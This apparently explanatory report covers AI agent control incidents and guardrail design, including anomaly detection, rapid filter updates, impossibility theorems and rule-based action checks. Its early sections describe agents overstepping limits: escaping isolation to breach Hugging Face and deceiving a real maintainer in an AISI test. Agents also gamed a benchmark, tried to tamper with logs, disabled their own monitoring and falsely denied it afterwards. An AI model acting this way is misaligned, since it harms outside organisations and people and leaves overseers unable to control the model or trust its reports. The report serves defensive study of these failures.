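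Agents can also get worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI found this in its own models, and found that training them to remember instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either finding, so it is unclear how quickly recall gets worse or how much the training helped.

### OpenAI's pause and its new monitor

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It reasoned that tests should resemble real use in the kinds of task they contain and how long those tasks last. It reports that better performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also gave users a better view of long sessions and more control over them.

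The main new guardrail was a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. The evaluations come from known failures, but the monitor checks against something closer to a stated requirement, so it could in principle catch a workaround that nobody has seen before. It still needs a constraint to compare the trajectory with, and a user who can recognise a false alarm.

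OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions low severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. That command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

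The replay has other limits. OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misaligned action each time, because its behaviour is partly random and the environments could not be reconstructed perfectly. Some of the improvement could therefore come from runs in which the model did nothing wrong, although OpenAI's claim is about actions the safeguards caught. OpenAI does not report how many situations it replayed, what share of actions the monitor missed or how often it interrupted harmless work. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and needed tuning to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The most important limit is that the replay used the situations that had prompted the new safeguards, so it tests protection against a recurrence and provides little evidence about a new kind of failure.

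OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence that its agents might have been behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking part in ExploitGym evaluations. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research work such as these evaluations.

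To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had disabled the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber tasks. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its public products, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. This left isolation as the main barrier. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service for installing software, which was connected to the outside.

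The agents crossed four boundaries: they communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately, took control of shared infrastructure, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, running code on 41 worker processes on its dataset servers and downloading four private code repositories.

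Isolation failed, but so did the response to earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting disallowed internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, and over two days OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the weaknesses it had identified.
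- On 7 July, the cyber evaluations resumed. The next day, agents reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw and set up a new message board.

The fixes of 5 and 6 July were purely reactive guardrails. They closed the known routes, and agents with the same unfinished tasks found another within days.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a general way to cheat on the benchmark, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. Much of their effort therefore went into defeating a check they expected to face. OpenAI says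 none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

The independent evidence is limited. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening reposted by beSpacific (2026). They could not query the model responsible for most of the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the analysis to that one week in July. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

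OpenAI also argues that its production safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product Codex cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

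These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered, but OpenAI obtained the results after it knew what had happened and reports no false positive rates. A lower rate per agent is also less reassuring when one agent that finds a way out can show it to the others.

### Real targets in a British evaluation

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while trying to solve a simulated cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents went beyond the limits of the task, which AISI had meant to stay inside the simulation, but they did not break out of the sandbox.

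AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 such unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online.

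In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it.

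No technical guardrail blocked the agents from reaching these targets. AISI had no real-time monitor for the evaluation. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour, but by then the activity had gone on for about three days. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing their internet access, because such instructions did not seem clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

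Errors in some task prompts led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended scope. As at OpenAI, an apparently impossible task may have pushed the agent towards forbidden routes. This is only a partial explanation because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

### Agents that disabled their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which the boundary that agents crossed was human oversight. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, both agents were doing routine coding work that required no change to their safeguards.

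One agent, running on GPT Sol 6.1, was creating evaluation tasks from employee feedback. It was instructed not to send messages about the task, and it interpreted this as including safety notifications to the researchers. The other, running on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program to a new system and disabled its guardrails because it believed the reference version called for this. When researchers asked, the agent wrongly denied having turned anything off.

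These guardrails were outside the agents' reasoning, but the agents could still interfere with them. OpenAI is changing auto-review so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. This should prevent the same failure, but OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for why the agents acted as they did. It is investigating whether they were too persistent or tended specifically to evade monitoring. If they were too persistent, protecting the monitor treats only one symptom, and the agents may remove other safeguards that get in their way.

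### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such events during training and evaluation. The document uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

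National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition of an incident. At least one agent must do something significant and uninstructed, and this must undermine the operator's rules or safeguards, whether these are "explicit or implicit". The rules or safeguards must be meant to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it, so the results of a prompt injection do not count. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

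The word "implicit" in the definition matters most for failures that no rule named. AISI's agents had no written instruction to leave real people alone, but the limits of their simulated exercise implied one. A definition that covered only explicit rules would have excluded this case, which was the most serious.

The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify because some of the agents acted on messages from other agents, and the definition as reported leaves unclear whether an agent that leads others to misbehave is an adversarial source. Treating the agents as a group avoids this problem, since nobody outside the group directed the attack.

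Critics object to the exclusion of prompt injection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls it a blind spot and criticises the practices for addressing laboratories rather than the organisations their agents harm. The exclusion helps investigators because a planted instruction and an agent's own departure from its task need different remedies. It is less useful in the first hours of an incident, when responders may not yet know which one they face.

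### Whether anyone could have foreseen these failures

OpenAI described its long-horizon model's behaviour as "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". AISI said it had not anticipated the extent and severity of its agents' actions. Security specialists have been less willing to call such events unforeseen. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed warnings. The title of the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* implies that such events were foreseen.

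The two sides are partly answering different questions. A developer can truthfully say that its tests missed a behaviour, even if other people expected it. METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Whether a failure was foreseeable also depends on how precisely someone must have described it beforehand.

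| Failure | Already known | New |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet again on 8 July | Agents had done so in May, and responders had just closed other routes | The flaw they used |
| About 1,200 agents share a message board | Agents in separate runs had exchanged notes since May | The scale, and a coordinated attack on an outside company |
| An agent deceives a real maintainer in AISI's test | Open internet access carried a recognised risk, and researchers had discussed such deception in theory | Sustained deception of a real person without an instruction |
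| Agents disable their monitoring during routine work | Agents had got round other safeguards in July | The misread instructions that led to it |

The critics have the stronger case about the breakout of 8 July, which was only a new instance of a known kind on the scale of novelty used earlier. Even the choice of target had a precedent, since agents in May had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in unrelated work. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

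AISI's case was more novel, at least to AISI, but it still broke the familiar principle that people who have not agreed to take part in a test should not become its targets. None of the failures clearly belongs to the most distant degree, where nobody has described the failure or a principle that would cover it. But incident reports are a poor place to look for such failures, because somebody has to recognise a failure before reporting it. Even recognisable failures can go unnoticed. Mitiga's co-founder cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which went undetected for 72 days.

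Hindsight also makes a general expectation look more precise than it was. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* said he had expected ruthless, deceptive pursuit of arbitrary goals, but had not accurately predicted the details. That expectation was too vague to turn into a deny-list rule. It could still have justified a stricter boundary, because operators can keep a test environment away from the internet without predicting which flaw an agent will find. Under the US practices, operators should now design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

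The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents came from materially different control failures, and that treating them as the same problem would lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI's barrier to the internet failed, while AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools for their task. Stricter isolation would have helped in both cases, but AISI would also have had to distinguish legitimate uses of the connection from harmful ones.

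Ordinary permissions have the same problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a research agent that is allowed to inspect a project's code but not to contact its maintainer. If both activities use the same website and account, permission to use the site allows both.

Developers also have to keep their risk judgements up to date. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. OpenAI had not required misalignment monitoring for models at the level of GPT-6 Luna because it considered them less capable.

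## Detecting the unfamiliar and updating filters after each failure

A guardrail with no example of a new failure may still detect that something is unusual. Anomaly detection does this by learning what normal behaviour looks like and flagging departures from it. It needs no examples of harm, but it does need a good sample of legitimate behaviour. Developers can also accept that some failures will get through and concentrate on updating the filter quickly after each one. They can do this only after a failure has occurred and somebody has noticed it.

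### How anomaly detection works

An anomaly detector has a model of normal behaviour, a score for how far a new case lies from it, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built one for prompts after working with the toll-road company Transurban on its customer-service assistant. Their detector converts each prompt *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*) from inside GPT-2, a small language model. From the training data it computes the average list *μ* for safe prompts, another average for unsafe ones, and a matrix *Σ* that records how the numbers vary together. The distance from a new prompt to either average is

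*d*(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The term *Σ*⁻¹ gives less weight to departures in directions where ordinary prompts already differ a lot. The detector flags the prompt if the smaller of the two distances exceeds the threshold. The best threshold in their tests was the 99th percentile of the training distances, which about 1% of the training prompts exceed.

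Other detectors measure how improbable a text is under a language model, or use an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A large error in the rebuilt version suggests that the input differs from the training data.

An anomaly detector works much like an allow list, since it permits whatever resembles past legitimate behaviour. It is not reactive, but both depend on their makers to anticipate the variety of legitimate use.

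### Intrusion detection

Security researchers tried this approach on computer break-ins long before AI agents existed. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed using records of logins, commands and file accesses to build a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior. A large departure from that profile could reveal a break-in, even one that used a method nobody had described before.

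More than 20 years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators still relied mainly on signatures of known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), they argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training data than at finding meaningful outliers. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. An alert also shows only that something is different, so the analyst has to work out whether it matters.

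*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a 2026 study of intrusion detection, calls behaviour-based detection the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. But it also finds that such detectors, used alone, still "alert far too often". They became much more precise when the system gave rare signals more weight and added up the signals for each user or device.

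### Detectors for agent trajectories

Generic anomaly detectors have done poorly on agents. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested several on a mix of normal and altered trajectories, and none achieved an F1 above 0.69. One common method, the isolation forest, had a precision of 0.43 on a set where about 46% of the trajectories were anomalous, so it did no better than flagging at random.

Advani's own detector learned from 5,752 normal trajectories. It checks whether the plan fits the task and whether the detector can rebuild the sequence of steps. It reached an F1 between 0.88 and 0.94 and took about 32 milliseconds per trajectory, while the language models Advani prompted as judges through online services took more than half a second. But GPT-5 had created the anomalies by inserting one to three out-of-place steps, such as a search for new apps during a task about a phone plan. The detector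 also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections. Neither collection contained normal runs, so these results give no false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. F1 also fell with trajectory length, from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for more than ten.

*AegisUI* (2026) shows how much labelled examples can help. The study tested detectors on 200 malicious and 600 harmless user-interface descriptions produced for agent systems. A classifier trained on labelled examples caught 148 of the malicious ones with 3 false alarms, while an autoencoder caught 147 with 39 false alarms. The comparison gives the classifier an advantage if its training data contained the same kinds of attack as the test, as is usually the case.

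In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made sure that the failures in their test were new to their guards by training them on a dataset that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, scheming and lying about tool calls. For example, tool calls always succeeded in the training data. In one test, a call failed and the assistant told the user it had worked. The guard judged the conversation safe, but the anomaly detector flagged it because the error message was unfamiliar.

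With its threshold set to raise few false alarms on familiar conversations, the guard alone caught an average of 39% of failures across the seven new kinds. Adding two anomaly detectors raised the average to 45%, so the combined system still missed more than half. The detectors take little compute, yet they improved detection more than switching to a guard with 20 times as many parameters did.

Detectors also have trouble in environments they weren't trained on. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on one collection of agent trajectories and tested them on AgentDojo. None ranked hijacked trajectories above normal ones better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. These were classifiers, not pure anomaly detectors, but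 both kinds depend on training data that resembles later use.

The AlignmentCheck monitor did much better, with an AUC of 0.930 and no training on either collection. It prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. This criterion, like the one in OpenAI's trajectory monitor, comes from a stated requirement rather than statistics of past behaviour, which may explain why it worked in a new environment.

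### Why unusual and harmful are different properties

Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and their monitors flagged 98.4% of them. The rate fell to 7.6% after the researchers supplied just 20 harmless Swahili samples, but someone first had to establish that the unfamiliar conversations were harmless.

Deviations in agents' behaviour are often innocent too. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared what add-on packages for agents declare with what they do, and found that 81.1% of the deviations it classified had causes other than an attack. Even reading one file and writing to another without declaring it, which sounds suspicious, was adversarial in only 8% of cases.

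Some researchers count more than harmful behaviour as anomalous. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes trajectories that took longer than necessary to achieve the same result, and inefficiency makes up about a third of its anomalies. Its detector reached an average F1 of 0.818 across normal and anomalous trajectories. In 53.8% of cases, it identified the faulty step and gave a matching description of the error. Because the detector learned from labelled anomalies, it is closer to a reactive classifier than its name suggests.

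Harmful behaviour can also look normal. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), researchers looked for AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. They built a "behavioural twin" of such an agent, an ordinary program that runs the same script with the same connection pattern and differs only in the remote service it contacts. A detector that ignores the remote service must flag both or neither. No amount of behavioural data can show whether an organisation has authorised a program, because that depends on the organisation's policy.

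A small amount of labelled data can help a detector distinguish unsafe prompts from those that are only unfamiliar. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained a detector only on safe data, then tested it on harmless prompts from two unfamiliar sources. The detector wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of them, depending on the language model. Calibrating it with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data reduced the rate to at most 4.1%. However, the calibration samples came from the same two sources as the test prompts, so those sources were no longer completely unfamiliar.

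*Hodoscope* (2026) groups similar actions and highlights those that one set of agents takes much more often than another, for example when two models attempt the same benchmark. A person then examines the highlighted actions and decides whether they are harmful. This method needs no list of misbehaviours, but it is better suited to investigations after the event than to guardrails that must decide before each action.

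### The base-rate problem

The rarer harm is, the more heavily false alarms outnumber real ones. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector misses 10% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

- It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions.
- It flags about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones.
- Of its 5,009 alarms, 9 are real, or about one in 557.

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewers need about 417 hours to find nine harmful actions. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only nine harmless actions in a million.

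The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of cases that are harmful, *R* is the share of harmful cases the detector catches, and *F* is its false positive rate. When *π* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *F*, and catching the last few harmful cases hardly changes it.

Published tests tend not to show how many false alarms a detector raises when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent monitors. In test sets that also contained normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. In their own test, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. AlignmentCheck, despite its better AUC, had a precision of 0.096 at the same attack rate when it ran on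 an open model with its standard decision rule.

The same effect appears in *StepShield* (2026). A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the trajectories in which an agent went rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test trajectories were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were correct. If ten trajectories in a million were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 5,900 would be correct.

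Starting with the highest scores doesn't always help reviewers find the true alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were about safe trajectories, and that true and false alarms often had similar scores.

False alarms also build up over a long task. If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task of 100 actions has a 39% chance of at least one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured this effect for prompt-injection detectors that read tool results. One detector flagged 0.9% of harmless results, which would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1%.

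Applying the detector only where harm is more likely or more serious can improve precision. Suppose only 10,000 of the million actions are irreversible, and these include all ten harmful ones. The same detector would raise about 59 alarms, nine of them real. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also recommends stronger monitoring where stakes are high and actions are hard to reverse, and warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators. This approach requires knowing in advance which actions can do serious harm, but not how an agent will come to take them.

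A second check on each alarm also helps. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 25 false alarms and eight real ones would remain. In practice, two detectors often make errors on the same unusual cases, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Updating a filter after a failure

In fast updating, each time developers detect a failure, they label it, retrain the filter and redeploy it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed this as an alternative to building a filter that resists every jailbreak from the start, because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release.

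The researchers tested six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 attempted variations per strategy, which the researchers used to retrain an input filter. With one example per strategy, the best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. Against unseen variants, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. For example, the defence might learn from requests encoded in a Caesar cipher and then face requests in Morse code. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without the generated variations and about 1.3% with the largest number of them.

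This is strong evidence that one example can protect against a whole family of attacks, but it does not show protection against a new family, because the test included only strategies that already had an example.

AdaptiveGuard combines fast updating with anomaly detection, which finds new training examples for the filter. Yang and colleagues first showed the need for updates by testing LlamaGuard-8B on 100 harmful prompts, written plainly and disguised in three ways that they treated as absent from the model's training data.

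| Form of the prompt | Share LlamaGuard-8B blocked |
|---|---|
| Plain language | 72% |
| Instructions that assemble the request from fragments (SmartGPT) | 50% |
| Request embedded in program code (Code Chameleon) | 20% |
| Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters, digits and symbols | 12% |

The test measured only whether the filter blocked the prompts, not whether the disguised ones would have worked on the model behind it.

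The researchers' own filter flagged 95.5% of prompts from ten jailbreak types as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%. It then updated itself on one prompt at a time, changing only a small set of added parameters. It reached its best detection rate for each type after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longest. Updating caused little forgetting, as the F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 0.85 and varied by no more than 0.004. It was 0.80 when the researchers retrained all the parameters instead.

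The test was easier than real use would be. The researchers had trained the detector to recognise unfamiliar prompts using 17,176 other jailbreaks, and they updated the filter using only correctly detected jailbreaks. Most importantly, every unfamiliar prompt in the test was an attack. In real use, a harmless question in Zulu might also trigger an update, and the filter could then learn to block Zulu.

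*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from the customer traffic of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. AdaptiveGuard did well on disguised requests but failed on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, with an F1 of 0.19. This misinformation looked like ordinary text, so the anomaly detector never triggered an update.

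According to Sangfor, its own system relies on a security team to confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the filter. The company reports that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. It also reports that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The system failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over.

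Ming and colleagues also tested each version on threats it had not yet learned, which shows whether earlier updates help with later failures.

| Threat | F1 of the original filter | F1 just before training on the threat | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
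| Role-play jailbreaks | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Training the filter on a threat almost solved that threat, but the updates before that training brought only small gains against it. For example, five updates raised the filter's score on requests disguised as mathematics by only 0.11 before it was trained on them. The filter kept what it had learned because each version trained again on the selected data from all the earlier threats.

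Newer systems try to find threats sooner. *GuardrailAgent* updates from outside sources and its own experience, and both improved its detection. Sangfor's system looks for clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations, and the company's security team decides whether each cluster represents a new harm, a harmless change or noise. Ming and colleagues keep this human step partly because, if updates were fully automatic, an attacker could train the filter to make mistakes by sending it misleading examples.

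### What the first victim pays

Fast updating protects later victims at the expense of earlier ones. If successful attacks arrive at a rate of *r* per hour and each causes a loss *L*, the expected loss before the repair is

loss = *r* × *L* × (time to notice + time to update)

At five successful attacks an hour, a 16-hour update allows 80 more attacks, while a manual process of 40 to 90 hours allows 200 to 450. The faster update is worthwhile if each attack does minor damage that the operator can undo. But if the failure first goes unnoticed for as long as the fabricated police tip did, 72 days, the difference between a 16-hour and a 90-hour update is negligible.

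Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify a successful jailbreak after the response has gone out, but defenders may not be paying attention. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's defences with prompt injections. The owner of the defence returned within a week after only 27% of successful attacks. When owners changed a defence after a breach, half of the changes came within about three hours. Later attacks of the same family succeeded 55% of the time against unchanged defences and less often against changed ones.

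Developers can learn about some failures before a customer is harmed. Sangfor's team also learns about attacks from its own testers, research papers and security forums, and Peng and colleagues recommend paying outsiders to report weaknesses. If no tester finds a failure first, the training example comes from an incident that has already harmed a user or organisation.

This is why the strategy fails when harm is irreversible. Partnership on AI lists making payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages among the actions that an agent cannot undo. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, updating the filter an hour later cannot restore them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. Faster updates cannot solve this, because the method begins only after the first failure.

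### What theory rules out

Several theorems show that perfect detection is impossible under certain conditions. In the oldest, from the 1980s, Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. The proof assumes the procedure must handle arbitrary programs, always give an answer and never be wrong. Antivirus software avoids the theorem by dropping one of these requirements. It can miss some viruses, block some harmless programs, or refuse to run anything it can't classify.

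In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar classes even though its training data contain none. They develop results that Fang and others first presented in 2022. To meet their standard, a detector given enough data must come close to the best possible performance across a range of situations. They prove that in some settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, no learning method can achieve this. They also identify practical settings in which it is possible.

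Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory "highly pessimistic" and note that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. Several negative results become positive under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Both papers are about recognising the unfamiliar, so even a detector that met the strict standard would not identify which unfamiliar cases were harmful.

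The theorems closest to AI guardrails come from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main result is that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from the harmless ones. It has four main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
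- The filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
- The filter must accept the harmless prompts with high probability.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long computation to solve.

Two further theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through either a shared secret or a public encryption key. Another theorem is about filtering outputs. For any model, there exist a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, and it again assumes time-lock puzzles.

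Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This conclusion goes further than their theorems, which prove only that some models defeat every such filter.

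These results concern worst cases, so they don't rule out a useful filter. A filter that stops 95% of the attacks people actually attempt can be valuable even if a perfect one is impossible. How often a particular filter fails has to be measured.

The theorems also allow a filter that refuses when unsure. Cohen's theorem is about a perfect detector, which would never refuse a harmless program, so it doesn't rule out a filter that sometimes does. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues applies only if the filter accepts a wide variety of harmless prompts, so a filter can avoid it by accepting fewer. Transurban's earlier assistant accepted only choices from fixed menus, so nobody could hide an instruction in the input. The company replaced it because customers could not ask questions in their own words.

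## Checking actions against explicit rules before they run

Transurban's fixed menus protected its assistant by limiting what customers could enter. Developers can instead limit what an agent may do by writing explicit rules and checking each proposed action against them before it runs. Such rules do not depend on recognising an attack or unusual behaviour.

### The argument for rules about effects

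The case for this approach rests on three premises:

1. An agent can harm people and systems outside itself only through its actions, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting a file.
2. These actions are far fewer in kind than the causes that can lead to them.
3. Software can often work out what an action would do before running it, without knowing why the agent proposed it.

If all three conditions hold, a rule about effects can stop a failure even when nobody foresaw its cause. For example, a company whose payment software required a manager's approval for every payment above $500 had some protection against prompt injection before anyone had thought of that attack.

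Each premise has exceptions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, which a list of outward-facing actions might well have left out. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) state in *ActGov* that their system assumes no action can have an outside effect without first passing the check. A shop's agent with three tools can take only a few kinds of action, but a coding agent usually has a shell, a single tool that can run almost any command. An action's effect can also depend on facts the software does not have, such as whether a customer sent the goods back.

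People who write explicit rules therefore still have to foresee harmful effects, but not their causes. For example, someone who sets a limit on refunds has to realise that an agent might refund too much, but does not have to predict how.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

A guardrail of this kind works in four steps:

1. It intercepts the tool call that the agent proposes.
2. It reduces the call and its context to a short list of facts.
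3. It evaluates the policy, meaning the explicit set of rules, on those facts.
4. It allows the call, denies it or asks a person.

Suppose a customer paid $80 for an order and the shop has already refunded $50. The agent now proposes refunding another $40. The guardrail reads the proposed amount from the call's arguments and looks up the other two amounts in the shop's payment records:

paid = 80, refunded = 50, proposed = 40

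The policy contains one rule, that total refunds may not exceed the amount paid:

refunded + proposed ≤ paid

The left side comes to 90, so the guardrail denies the call. It would do so whichever of these had led to the proposal:

- An attacker planted an instruction in a message that the agent read.
- The $50 already included this $40 refund, but the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived, so the agent repeated the call.
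- The shop owed the customer 40 Danish kroner, or about $6, and the agent misread the amount as dollars.

A detector trained on prompt injections might catch the planted instruction, but it isn't trained to flag a repeated call or a misread currency.

Suppose the agent proposes a $30 refund for a customer who is not entitled to any further refund. The total would be exactly $80, so the guardrail allows it. An injection or a mistake could cause this smaller refund just as easily. The rule caps the shop's loss on the order but doesn't check whether the customer is entitled to the money. Checking that would require other facts, such as a record of returned goods.

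The check is also only as reliable as the facts it uses. If the guardrail took the refunded amount from the agent's own account of the conversation, an agent that had forgotten the earlier refunds would pass. The guardrail also has to count each approved refund before it checks the next one. Otherwise, if the agent proposed two $30 refunds at once, the guardrail would check each against the $50 already refunded and allow both, bringing the total to $110.

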